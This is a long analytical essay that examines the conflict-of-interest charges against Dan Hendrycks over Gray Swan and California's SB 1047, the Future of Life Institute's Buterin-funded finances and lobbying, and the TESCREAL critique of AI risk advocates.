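Copies of the article have different dates. Gorrell (2024), *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, is dated June 19, but the full article describes Hendrycks' July 2 testimony, so that date must be a mistake. The copy on the publisher's site, Pirate Wires (2024), is dated July 19, which also fits its statement that Gray Swan had launched "on Tuesday".

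Neither Pirate Wires nor Gray Swan's statement gives the date when Hendrycks and his co-founders started the company. If they started it before Wiener contacted the Center, it would be hard to portray as a bet on his bill. Hendrycks would still have a conflict of interest, however. He had defended the bill online soon after its introduction, and by July he was doing so as the co-founder of a company that might benefit from it.

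### Could Gray Swan have been one of the auditors?

Gray Swan launched with two products, Shade and Cygnet. Shade is software that automatically attacks AI models to find their weaknesses, and Cygnet is a language model built to resist such attacks. Brandon Gorrell, who wrote the Pirate Wires article, called Gray Swan an "AI safety compliance company" and argued that SB 1047 would create a market for it.

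The audit requirement changed several times while the bill moved through the legislature.

| Version of the bill | Third-party audits |
| --- | --- |
| Before the June 18 hearing | Optional; the state would set up a scheme to accredit auditors |
| Privacy committee's amendments, June | Compulsory from January 1, 2028, by an auditor the state has accredited |
| July 3 text, current during the dispute | Yearly certificate of compliance from a third-party auditor |
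| Final text, late August | Yearly independent audit from January 1, 2026 |

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* shows that the July 3 version was current until August 19. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) summarised that version without giving a start year for audits. So when Gorrell wrote, the first compulsory audit was either about 17 months away or, if the committee's date still applied, nearly three and a half years away.

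The amendments also weaken the idea that Hendrycks helped write a guaranteed market for his company into the bill. For its first four months, SB 1047 did not require anyone to hire an auditor, and the privacy committee presented the added requirement as its own. The Action Fund may have asked for it, since sponsors often talk to committee staff, but Pirate Wires offered no evidence that it did.

Hendrycks argued that the bill's audits were the wrong kind for Gray Swan. He compared them to the work of the accounting firm PwC, saying they would check whether a developer had done what it said it had done, not whether its testing was good enough. The bill's final text mostly supports him. Auditors would have assessed the developer's compliance and internal controls, and safety protocols had to be specific enough for a third party to see whether the developer had followed them. But the distinction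 is not quite that clear, because developers also had to take "reasonable care" in their testing, and an auditor could hardly judge that without some view of whether the tests were any good.

A firm with Gray Swan's skills could therefore have moved into auditing. Gorrell pointed out that Hendrycks had said only that this was not the company's "intention or the plan", which left room for the plan to change. Gray Swan (2024) stated more firmly a week later that it was not an AI compliance auditor and would not become one. It could still have reversed that position, but it had a commercial reason not to, because it could not credibly act as an independent auditor of a developer to which it sold tests or safeguards.

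### Would the bill have sold more testing tools?

Gorrell's better argument, compared with the one about audits, was that Gray Swan could profit from the bill without auditing anyone. He wrote that an auditor needs something to examine, and that a tool like Shade could collect the data. Gray Swan could also sell services that developers would want to include in their safety protocols.

Gray Swan didn't really answer this in its statement. The company said it had not designed its products to satisfy the bill's *auditing* requirements, but the demand Gorrell described would come mainly from the *testing* requirements. It also said its business model was independent of the bill. That may well be true, but the bill could still have increased its sales, because any developer facing a fine of $10 million or more would have had a new reason to look for weaknesses before release.

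The extra demand would still have been limited. SB 1047 would have required developers to test their models but let them do it themselves, and the largest developers already employed people to do this. The privacy committee noted that the required risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. If those claims were true, much of the spending would have happened anyway.

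There were also very few potential customers. The law firm Foley & Lardner estimated that the largest training run until then, for Google's Gemini Ultra, had used about 5 × 10^25 operations, half the bill's threshold. The firm expected models to pass it within a year. Orrick (2024), another law firm, wrote on July 19 that no publicly disclosed model exceeded the threshold and that the bill was unlikely to affect most businesses that develop or use AI.

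Invented numbers can give a rough sense of how much Gray Swan might have gained. Five large developers took positions on the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while xAI and, after amendments, Anthropic supported it. Suppose each trained one covered model a year and the law led each to spend an extra $1 million on outside testing, or 1% of the minimum cost of training a covered model. The extra spending would total $5 million a year. If Gray Swan won a fifth of it, its revenue would rise by $1 million a year, and Hendrycks would own only part of the company. The true figures could easily be several times higher or lower.

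A million dollars a year is little compared with what AI companies spend, but it would have mattered to a new start-up. Gorrell reported only one contract, worth about £129,000, with the British government. He argued that it put Gray Swan close to regulators and in a position to promote a similar law in Britain. A simpler reading is that Gray Swan had found a customer without SB 1047, which supports the company's claim that it didn't need the bill.

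Hendrycks might have gained more if other states had passed similar laws. Orrick warned that they might do so with lower thresholds, which would have covered many more developers. Gorrell also suggested that Gray Swan's tools could become the accepted standard for safety, giving Hendrycks "enormous power" over the industry. This has some basis, since developers would have had to consider industry best practices under the bill's final text. But they would also have had to consider guidance from federal and state agencies, and Gray Swan was a new company with two products, far from being able to set the standard for Google.

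The charge is therefore partly sound. The bill could plausibly have brought the company revenue, but only indirectly, and the value of Hendrycks' stake is unknown because Gray Swan's statement did not include it.

### Late disclosure and quick divestment

Hendrycks is most open to criticism for the timing of his disclosure. When he testified on July 2, Gray Swan was still operating in secret, so the public could not have known that a witness for the bill had co-founded an AI security company. He may have told Wiener or the committee's staff in private, but neither Pirate Wires nor Gray Swan mentions any disclosure before the launch. One sentence in his testimony would have solved the problem. Disclosing the company before its launch might have been commercially inconvenient, but that is a weak reason to leave legislators uninformed.

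After the launch, Gray Swan's website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", so the connection was easy to find. He called himself an adviser in his replies to critics, and Gorrell fairly objected that this left out "co-founder".

Nine days after the launch, and six days after the article, Gray Swan announced that Hendrycks had decided to divest his entire stake and would stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. The company said he was doing so to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict", which understated the problem because the conflict was real. Gray Swan also took no position on SB 1047 in the statement, which separated the company from its adviser's campaign.

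Hendrycks gave up his financial interest in Gray Swan after his July testimony but before the most important votes, in late August. As an unpaid adviser, he kept his ties to his co-founders and some reason to want the company to do well. These interests are much weaker than equity, and few conflict-of-interest policies would forbid them. He could have cut these ties by leaving the company altogether, or he could have kept his shares and withdrawn from the campaign. He chose to give up the shares and keep supporting the bill.

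Hendrycks's decision to give up his stake in Gray Swan is some evidence about his motives. If profit had driven his support for SB 1047, his side's enthusiasm would probably have faded once the profit was gone, but the Action Fund backed the bill to the end. After the veto, Calvin called it a "dangerous gamble" in a California State Senate press release and promised to keep campaigning. The evidence is not very strong, because a reversal in July would have been humiliating and keeping the stake would have hurt the bill. Still, Hendrycks had signed warnings about extinction in 2023, more than a year before Gray Swan launched. It seems more likely that his worries about AI led him to both the company and the bill than that the company led him to the bill.

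### The $20 million, xAI and Scale AI

Alexander wrote after the veto that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in AI company equity because "trolls" were using it to discredit his lobbying. After readers questioned this, Alexander corrected himself in a footnote. He wrote that the Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and that the $20 million was equity in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that Hendrycks says he turned down. The figure therefore depends on Hendrycks' own account of an offer and does not measure what he gave up in July 2024.

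Hendrycks advises xAI on safety for a salary of $1. He declined shares in the company and holds no equity in it. An adviser with $20 million of xAI shares would have had a far bigger conflict over SB 1047 than Hendrycks had through Gray Swan, although it is hard to say whether the shares would have inclined that adviser to support or oppose the bill. The bill would have imposed costs on xAI if it trained a large enough model, but it would have imposed the same costs on OpenAI and Google, which were further ahead.

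Hendrycks still advised Elon Musk's xAI, which would have to obey the law he was promoting, and Musk endorsed the bill. Alexander guessed that Hendrycks deserved much of the credit for the endorsement. If that is right, Hendrycks influenced the company, whereas critics who say that safety advocates work for AI firms mean that the firms influence the advocates. But Musk had worried about AI for years and may have needed little persuading.

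In November 2024, Hendrycks became an adviser to Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations. Governor Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047 by then, so the role can't have affected Hendrycks's work on it. The role matters for his later advocacy, because a company that sells evaluations has an interest in laws that require them. He should disclose it whenever he recommends such laws, whatever Scale pays him.

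### Did the dispute affect the bill's fate?

The legislature passed SB 1047 about five weeks after Hendrycks' divestment. FastDemocracy's log of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, records 48 Assembly votes in favour on August 28. The Senate approved the final version the next day by 29 to 9, according to Alexander. The margin was narrower than in May, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and several members of Congress had come out against the bill since then, and any of them probably mattered more to senators than a stake Hendrycks had already agreed to give up.

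Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence. He did not mention Hendrycks, Gray Swan, the Center or any conflict of interest, or discuss the audit requirement.

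Newsom's silence about Hendrycks' stake is only weak evidence that it played no part in the veto, since a governor might not mention such a worry in a formal letter. But the bill's supporters did not blame the dispute either. Alexander dismissed Newsom's stated reasons as insincere and attributed the veto to wealthy technology investors with political influence over the governor, some of whom had invested in AI. Newsom's argument also fits poorly with Gorrell's, because a law that covered smaller models too, as the veto message seemed to suggest, would have given Gray Swan many more potential customers.

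California later adopted a narrower law, SB 53, also by Wiener. An early version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, according to *SB 53*, a September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. So California never created the mandatory audit market that critics had accused Hendrycks of trying to exploit.

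## Where did the Future of Life Institute's money come from, and what did it pay for?

Almost all of the Future of Life Institute's money comes from a single gift of cryptocurrency made in 2021 by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Unlike Hendrycks with Gray Swan, the Institute got nothing to sell from the gift, and Buterin has no say in how the Institute spends it. Critics, who have included Buterin since March 2026, have mostly objected to the gift's size, the lobbying it paid for, and the fact that nobody outside the Institute can take it back.

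### From a joke currency to about $500 million

In August 2020, someone using the name Ryoshi created Shiba Inu, a "meme coin" (a cryptocurrency that starts as an internet joke and has little use beyond speculation). Ryoshi sent half of all the coins to Buterin, who had not asked for them. According to Fortune (2021), Ryoshi reasoned that the coin would "grow and survive" as long as Buterin didn't sell.

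By the spring of 2021, Buterin's coins were worth more than $1 billion on paper. He expected the bubble to burst and hurried to get rid of them, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*. He swapped some for ether, Ethereum's currency, and donated the proceeds to several causes. He gave half of the remaining coins to CryptoRelief, a medical relief effort in India, and the other half to the Institute.

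The Institute's half had a book value of about $665.8 million. Buterin had expected it to bring in $10 million to $25 million, but the Institute raised about $500 million from it.

Book value is the number of coins multiplied by the market price on the day. But that price only holds for small sales, because a big seller soon runs out of buyers willing to pay it. Many meme coins trade in automated pools, which hold coins and money and set the price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. If a pool holds *x* coins and *y* dollars, the price is *y/x*, and someone who sells *d* coins receives *yd/(x + d)* dollars. However large *d* is, the seller can't get more than *y*, the money already in the pool.

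Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pool holds $20 million and coins worth another $20 million. Someone sells coins with a book value of $660 million, 33 times as many as the pool contains. The sale brings in 33/34 of $20 million, or about $19.4 million, which is 3% of book value. Buterin's guess was in that range, and the market was fragile. Fortune reported that the price of Shiba Inu fell 33% after his gift to India. The Institute could get far more than he guessed only because new buyers kept putting money in.

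The Institute still lost a lot of money between receiving the gift and using it. Its 2021 tax return, summarised in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, shows a $123.6 million loss on asset sales, which would be 19% of the gift's book value if the whole loss came from the coins. The Institute's *2023 financial statement* shows another $150.8 million lost on investments in 2022, but doesn't separate unsold coins from whatever the Institute had bought with the proceeds. After those losses and its running costs, it had about $385 million left to give away. The "$665 million" in later coverage is therefore much more than the Institute ever had available to spend.

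### Where the money went

In 2020, before the gift, the Institute took in only $481,825 in donations and paid its officers nothing. Open Philanthropy lists a $176,000 grant to it for 2020, which would be more than a third of that year's donations.

| Year | Total spending | Grants to other organisations | Net assets at year end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | $16.1 million | $13.4 million | $537.1 million |
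| 2022 | $379.0 million | $372.7 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $16.3 million | $9.2 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $17.4 million | $7.3 million | $5.1 million |
| 2025 | $46.2 million | $26.7 million | $4.3 million |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements*, and those for 2025 come from its *Financial Statements*, available through the German parliament's lobby register.

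Most of the $379 million that the Institute spent in 2022 went to other organisations, including some that its own leaders ran, so the total does not measure its spending on AI policy. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile for grant seekers, lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25 million for the Future of Life Foundation, and describes both as related organisations. Kindora's list omits roughly $180 million of the 2022 total. This gap in a commercial database is not evidence of concealment, since the Institute's full tax return should name any large American recipient.

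Lightcone now works as the Institute's endowment. At the end of 2022, Lightcone had $147.7 million, no employees and four directors, according to Siviq, which republishes tax filings. All four directors, Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, also sat on the Institute's board. In 2025 the Institute received $45.2 million from Lightcone, more than 99% of its revenue.

This arrangement makes the Institute's finances hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) puts its income for 2024 at about $85,000, while its tax return shows revenue of $21.3 million. Almost all of the difference is $21.05 million in investments that the Institute received, very probably from Lightcone, and that the annual report treats as a withdrawal from the endowment. The donor is largely the Institute under another name, so the usual measure of funding dependence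 is of very little use here, even though it shows the Institute relying on one donor far more heavily than Horizon does.

Some of the money went into donor-advised funds. Of the $13.4 million in grants that Intellispect counts for 2021, $10 million went to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Lightcone gave the same foundation another $10 million in 2022 for a donor-advised fund. Outsiders can trace a grant from such a fund to the Future of Life Institute only if the Institute publishes it, which it sometimes does. Its *2022 Annual Report* (2023) lists five grants with an "amount recommended" for each, including $1 million for Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and $1.1 million for Wise Ancestors, a biodiversity project.

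However, that report gives total expenditure for "FLI activities" in 2022 as $4.4 million and leaves out both the $372.7 million in grants and the size of Buterin's gift. Anyone could have checked the public tax return, but a legislator who read only the annual report would have thought the Institute was a small charity.

The gift also paid the salaries of the Institute's leaders. In 2024 Aguirre, the executive director, earned $474,839 before benefits, and Tegmark, the president, earned $457,840 from related organisations. Independent directors set their pay by comparing it with salaries at similar nonprofits, according to the 2024 filing on Siviq. Like most charity executives, the two men have a financial interest in their organisation's survival. But they have less reason than most to exaggerate the danger for a donor's benefit, because the Institute already has the money.

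### Lobbying in Brussels, Washington and Sacramento

The Institute's best-documented success is in the European Union's AI Act. In August 2021, a few months after the gift, it urged the European Commission to cover general-purpose AI, systems such as GPT-3 that can do many tasks. Slovenia, which then held the EU presidency, proposed leaving such systems out. In May 2022 France, which had taken over the presidency, proposed requirements for their developers instead. The European Parliament passed a version of the Act with such provisions in June 2023.

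The Institute calls its own role "instrumental". Politico largely supported that description in a report relayed by the Armenian site NEWS.am. Most people Politico asked thought the Institute had been effective in Brussels, although some worried that it distracted attention from more pressing problems. Google and Microsoft had argued against the Institute and lost, which counts against the view that it works for big technology companies.

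In the United States, the Institute concentrated on SB 1047 in 2024. That year it gave $250,000 to Encode, the youth group that co-sponsored the bill. Encode may well have supported the bill anyway, but a legislator who counted the two groups as independent supporters should have known that one was funding the other. The Institute gave another $150,000 to Tarbell, which pays journalists to report on harms from AI. For the same reason, news outlets that publish this work should tell readers where the money came from.

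How much the Institute spends on lobbying depends on what counts as lobbying. In 2022 it spent about $440,000 (10% of its $4.4 million operating budget) on EU advocacy staff and about $220,000 (5%) on US advocacy staff. In 2024 its whole programme of policy research, outreach and advocacy cost $5.3 million, but it reported only $277,827 in lobbying fees on its tax return. By Congress.wiki's count, its US federal lobbying filings, all through the law firm Dentons, total about $450,000 through March 2026. The Institute's entire 2024 policy programme, which covers several continents, cost about a quarter of the more than $20 million that Meta alone reported in federal lobbying that year.

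The gift made the Institute rich for an advocacy charity, but it still had far less money than the companies. Bordelon's March 2024 Politico article, "The little-known AI group that got $660 million", contrasted the Institute's low profile with its wealth. This was a fair subject, since few of the officials the Institute was lobbying could have guessed how much it had received.

InfluenceWatch, a conservative guide to advocacy groups, also relays the charge that the Institute's proposed limits on open-source AI would favour the technology giants. They could, because if the law makes it risky to release a model that anyone can download and modify, companies that keep their models private face less competition. But that would not show that those companies asked for the limits. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page rules out donations from Big Tech and from any AI company, naming Anthropic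 and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Musk did pay for the Institute's first research grants, long before he had an AI company of his own.

### Advertising and coalitions since 2025

The Institute's spending more than doubled in 2025, to $46.2 million. Grants accounted for most of the increase, but marketing spending also rose, from $1.0 million in 2023 to $1.9 million in 2024 and $5.8 million in 2025.

Much of the new effort aims at the general public. *Strange Bedfellows* (2026) describes a secret meeting in New Orleans one January, where the Institute gathered about 90 leaders from the left and right. Guests didn't know who else was coming until they arrived. The meeting led to Protect What's Human, a campaign with $8 million of advertising. That is more than the Institute spent on all its marketing in 2025, so some of the cost probably falls in 2026. Accounts for that year are unlikely to appear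 before mid-2027.

In March 2026 the coalition published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. The Institute also publishes an AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade the leading developers. In the first edition, in 2024, the experts found serious deficiencies at all six companies covered, including Anthropic. A new edition came out in the summer of 2026.

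Two days after the November midterms, Michael Kleinman, the Institute's head of US policy, said in *Statement* (2026) that the "pro-human movement" was winning. A charity like the Institute may not back candidates, and other groups paid for the campaigning. Some of the funding on the other side of the AI debate far exceeds the Institute's. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to industry-linked political groups before the midterms, though the total includes Anthropic's contributions.

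### Why Buterin distanced himself

In March 2026 Buterin wrote on X that he was no longer closely aligned with the Institute. He said he had chosen it in 2021 because its plans covered biological, nuclear and AI risks and included work on peace and on improving how people reason. He thought it had since turned to cultural and political campaigning.

Buterin feared that "large-scale coordinated political action with big money pools" would provoke a backlash and produce solutions that are both authoritarian and fragile. His examples of fragile solutions include training AI models or programming DNA synthesis machines to refuse dangerous requests, which he thinks people can easily get around. Governments might then try to close the gaps with authoritarian measures, such as banning open-source AI or backing one "approved" company. He would rather fund technology that helps people defend themselves,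 and has committed about $40 million to secure hardware and related research.

According to Buterin, the Institute answered that the world had changed since 2021, that artificial general intelligence now seemed close, and that somebody had to counter the AI companies' lobbying money. Aguirre and Tegmark make much the same case in their introduction to the 2024 annual report, arguing that companies under pressure to make a profit will keep cutting corners on safety if nobody oversees them, and that voluntary promises have proved inadequate.

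Buterin is right that the Institute's emphasis has changed, as the sixfold rise in marketing between 2023 and 2025 shows. But "turned" is a bit strong, because the Institute has worked on AI policy since 2017 and was lobbying over the AI Act within months of his gift. It also still funds other work, including about $620,000 in 2024 for university research on the consequences of nuclear war.

I think his worry about concentrated power is the most serious part of the argument, and it overlaps with the charge about open-source limits. It applies to some of the Institute's proposals much more than to others, since a treaty on autonomous weapons, for instance, would not give one approved company control of the industry. His point about backlash is harder to judge, because the companies would keep spending if the Institute stopped. His criticism deserves extra weight because he has no obvious financial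 reason to embarrass a group he made rich.

### Independence without much accountability

Buterin's post had no direct effect on the Institute's budget because his gift was unconditional, and the Institute says that he has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions. This independence lets the Institute say things that its biggest donor dislikes, but also lets it carry on if his objections are correct. Horizon, by contrast, could not so easily survive a break with Moskovitz and Tuna.

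Donors are a crude check on a charity, but they can stop funding work that fails. In place of that check, the Institute has a five-member board with a conflict-of-interest policy, and its directors and officers file yearly disclosures. The board is a fairly weak check. According to the Institute's tax filings, two members, Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark, have a family relationship. In 2025 the Institute paid one director $470,826 in salary and another $333,185 in consulting fees. Tallinn, a past donor, has the same vote as the other directors. Lightcone listed only one of its own four directors as independent in its 2022 filing.

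Outsiders also provide some checks on the Institute. Legislators can ignore it, and a teachers' union, which answers to its own members, can leave the coalition. The money will also run out eventually. At the 2025 rate of spending, the roughly $385 million left in 2022 would last just over eight years without investment returns or new gifts.

The endowment probably makes the Institute's warnings more credible, because it has no need to please an AI company or a billionaire who fears AI. That independence matters most when it assesses risks. But the endowment probably also makes its use of money less credible, because hardly anyone outside its leadership can make it reconsider how it chooses between research, lobbying and advertising. More directors from outside the founding circle would help, as would a full list of grants from its donor-advised funds.

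It should also publish what the endowment owns. At the end of 2022, Lightcone held $129.5 million in publicly traded securities and $11.6 million in privately held companies, but the data on Siviq do not list the individual holdings. An organisation that refuses donations from AI companies could still own their shares, which would give it a financial interest in the firms it wants governments to restrain.

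## Are AI risk experts captured by an ideology?

Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres count Vitalik Buterin and Jaan Tallinn, two past donors to the Future of Life Institute, among the billionaires who have funded a single ideological movement, which they call TESCREAL. They blame this movement for the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match or outdo people at most tasks. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and says Google fired her over her concerns about language models. Torres is a philosopher who spent about ten years in the movement before turning against it.

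"The TESCREAL Bundle", a paper published in the online journal First Monday in April 2024, presents good evidence that the ideologies in the acronym share people, money and a history. It presents much less evidence that this explains why experts warn about AI. Its best argument, which concerns safety testing, doesn't depend on ideology.

### Seven ideologies and five premises

| Ideology | Central idea |
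| --- | --- |
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds radically |
| Extropianism | The first organised form of transhumanism, from the early 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will soon far surpass human intelligence |
| Cosmism | People should colonise space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People should learn to reason and decide better |
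| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions |

Torres called transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation that the two had while writing the paper. Going by that conversation and by Jaiswal (2025), in a summary of *The TESCREAL Bundle*, their argument has five premises:

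1. The seven ideologies form one bundle, because they share people, funders and a history.
2. The bundle descends from twentieth-century eugenics through transhumanism, and the eugenicists' prejudices remain common within it.
3. These beliefs, at least as much as the desire for profit, explain why companies are trying to build AGI.
4. Nobody can properly test AGI for safety, because it has no defined use.
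5. Talk of "safety" and extinction helps companies pursue AGI while they avoid responsibility for the harm they already cause.

Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should give up on AGI and build systems with well-defined uses instead.

### People, money and eugenics

Torres's main example of the first premise in the Truthdig conversation was the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, expects a singularity and helped found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Torres said that listing such affiliations for one person after another had made the paper unmanageable, so they coined the acronym.

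The funders on their list also include Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman, Dustin Moskovitz and Marc Andreessen. Jaiswal says these people have together put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. That total probably includes investments in AI companies, since Moskovitz and Tuna have given a little over $5 billion to all causes. Adding grants and investments together is misleading, because a grant to a group that lobbies for AI regulation serves a different purpose from an investment in a company that would have to obey it.

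These communities do overlap, but the overlap is weak evidence of what any one member believes. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in Asterisk, a magazine with close ties to effective altruism, Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other galaxies. Gebru and Torres partly accept this, writing that not everyone who works towards AGI subscribes to these worldviews and that some people may not notice how close they are to them. This concession makes their claim about the movement more plausible, but it also means that a critic can't infer an expert's reasons from the conferences she attends.

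The second premise also has some historical support. The first eugenicists, following Francis Galton, wanted to "improve" the population by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres describe modern transhumanism as a second wave of eugenics that seeks to improve people through technology instead of selective breeding.

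The standard reply is that an idea's origins do not settle whether it is true. Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical method of regression, which researchers still use. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' own language about utopia and apocalypse to twentieth-century arguments over Christian theology, so judging views by their origins would count against both sides.

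Gebru and Torres answer that the prejudices are still there. Torres told the Truthdig audience that several leading longtermists had approvingly cited Charles Murray, whom Torres called "a noted racist", and the paper criticises the community's preoccupation with IQ. If such attitudes are as common as Gebru and Torres claim, that is a serious moral criticism and a good reason to doubt the community's judgment about whose interests AI should serve. But a handful of quotations can't show how common the attitudes are, and even if they are common, a legislator could not tell from that whether AI systems might escape human control.

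### Did ideology start the AI companies?

The third premise is more convincing about how the companies began than about why they continue. In Justin Hendrix's podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Torres said that two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had long been involved in the movement and started the company because they expected superhuman AI to be a turning point in history. Torres made similar claims about OpenAI and Anthropic, and argued that people would almost certainly not be discussing AGI today if the ideologies had never existed.

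Torres also acknowledged that Google, Microsoft and Amazon invested billions because they expected to profit. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defines AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. With that much money at stake, these companies would probably keep trying to build AGI even if every transhumanist on their staff resigned.

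This history is still embarrassing for outside experts. Some of the first people to worry about superhuman AI helped create the companies now trying to build it. That is a reason to scrutinize proposals from the same community to let a "responsible" company build it first. That concern doesn't apply to experts who want every company to stop.

### Testing a system with no defined use

Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the First Monday issue, gave Hendrix an example that illustrates the fourth premise. If engineers build an AI system only to diagnose disease, they have a good chance of understanding and controlling it, because they know which patients it will diagnose and what counts as a mistake. They cannot do the same for a system meant to do everything, because nobody can list all the tasks people will give it.

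This premise is partly right. No set of tests can show that a general system is safe for every use. But engineers can test for particular dangers, as SB 1047 would have required for biological weapons and cyberattacks. These tests can reveal the dangers they look for, but they provide little evidence about dangers that nobody thought to test for. Personal computers have no defined use either, so generality alone can't make a product unacceptable. Generality matters more as a system becomes more powerful and acts with less supervision.

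Experts who warn of catastrophe hold a similar view. Cohen, Kolt and Bengio argued in the journal Science that governments should prepare for AI systems that cannot be safely tested. The fourth premise therefore makes the warnings more credible, if anything, and its strength does not depend on transhumanism.

### Andreessen and Yudkowsky under one label

Some people in the bundle bitterly oppose each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, thinks that AGI built with current knowledge would kill everyone and wants to halt research indefinitely. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks that AI will save many lives and that people who delay it are responsible for the deaths it would have prevented. Still, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023) points out that Andreessen once called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

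Torres answers that "doomers" and "accelerationists" mainly disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everybody. Torres says people in both camps hope for a future of digital minds, space colonies and immortality. DAIR's page on *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres as calling the two visions "more or less identical."

Brennan concedes part of this. Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that most people would find strange, such as that human minds are not special and that intelligent beings descended from us should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections and free speech.

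The TESCREAL label can help an outsider follow an argument in Silicon Valley, but legislators need to know how likely AGI is to kill everyone. People who want the same future can disagree about that, and their disagreement matters more than their shared goal. Andreessen's firm helped to launch a super PAC network against state AI regulation, while Moskovitz and Tallinn have supported groups that want more of it, so calling all three TESCREALists doesn't help predict their politics. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of what people mean by AGI, warns more generally that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

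Similar objections have come from the left. James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh have argued that the attack on TESCREAL resembles a conspiracy theory, and that the left should develop its own hopeful ideas about technology. They made the case again in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). Torres told Hendrix that there was "maybe something to" the complaint that the left lacks an equally compelling vision.

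People can also fear AI without being longtermists. Torres explained the longtermist argument with an estimate that 10^58 people could live in the accessible universe, which makes even a tiny reduction in extinction risk seem more valuable than ending poverty. But an expert who thinks AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the next few decades doesn't need that estimate to be alarmed. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is an emergency on almost any moral view. As Brennan says, the real disagreement is whether the danger is that high.

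Torres rejects the TESCREAL ideology but, according to Brennan, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky also wants a halt but disagrees with Torres about nearly everything else, so wanting a halt can't be a reliable sign of TESCREAL belief.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who developed modern neural networks, are counterexamples to the claim that the warnings come only from within the TESCREAL bundle. Gebru agreed in the Truthdig conversation that neither man had belonged to it. Torres recalled that longtermists had once struggled to persuade people like them to take superhuman AI seriously.

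Gebru attributed Bengio's and Hinton's views to personal contact. She said that Bengio had talked to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and was "all of a sudden" a doomer, and she linked Hinton's views to his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Both influences may be real, but people also change their minds because someone gives them a good argument, and they usually hear it from a person they know. Gebru offered no evidence, such as a grant, a job or a refusal to consider objections, that would distinguish personal influence from a good argument.

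Her own examples suggest that contact isn't enough to convert people, since researchers with similar expertise and overlapping friends have ended up on different sides. She said Bengio's brother, once her manager, holds the opposite view. Bengio's former postdoctoral researcher Kyunghyun Cho has blamed effective altruism and similar ideologies for the focus on extinction.

If Bengio and Hinton learned the argument from the community, their agreement isn't fully independent evidence for it. It is still stronger evidence than the agreement of two lifelong members would be, because Bengio and Hinton had heard such ideas for years without accepting them. That at least shows they don't repeat the community's views automatically.

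### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

The fifth premise fits the companies better than it fits their outside critics. OpenAI and Anthropic present themselves as guardians of humanity, and Gebru and Torres have reason to say that this can draw attention away from underpaid data workers or the use of artists' work without consent. Gebru also pointed to Musk, who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and then announced his own AI company. But the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored a bill that OpenAI opposed, and the experts behind the Future of Life Institute's safety index found serious deficiencies at Anthropic. Companies could benefit from such groups' language, but they don't welcome everything the groups propose.

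Some critics also worry that warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms, whatever the speaker intends. Gebru complained that when Hinton was asked about her concerns on CNN, he treated them as minuscule beside his own. Nature's editors urged people to stop discussing an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* disputes their editorial.

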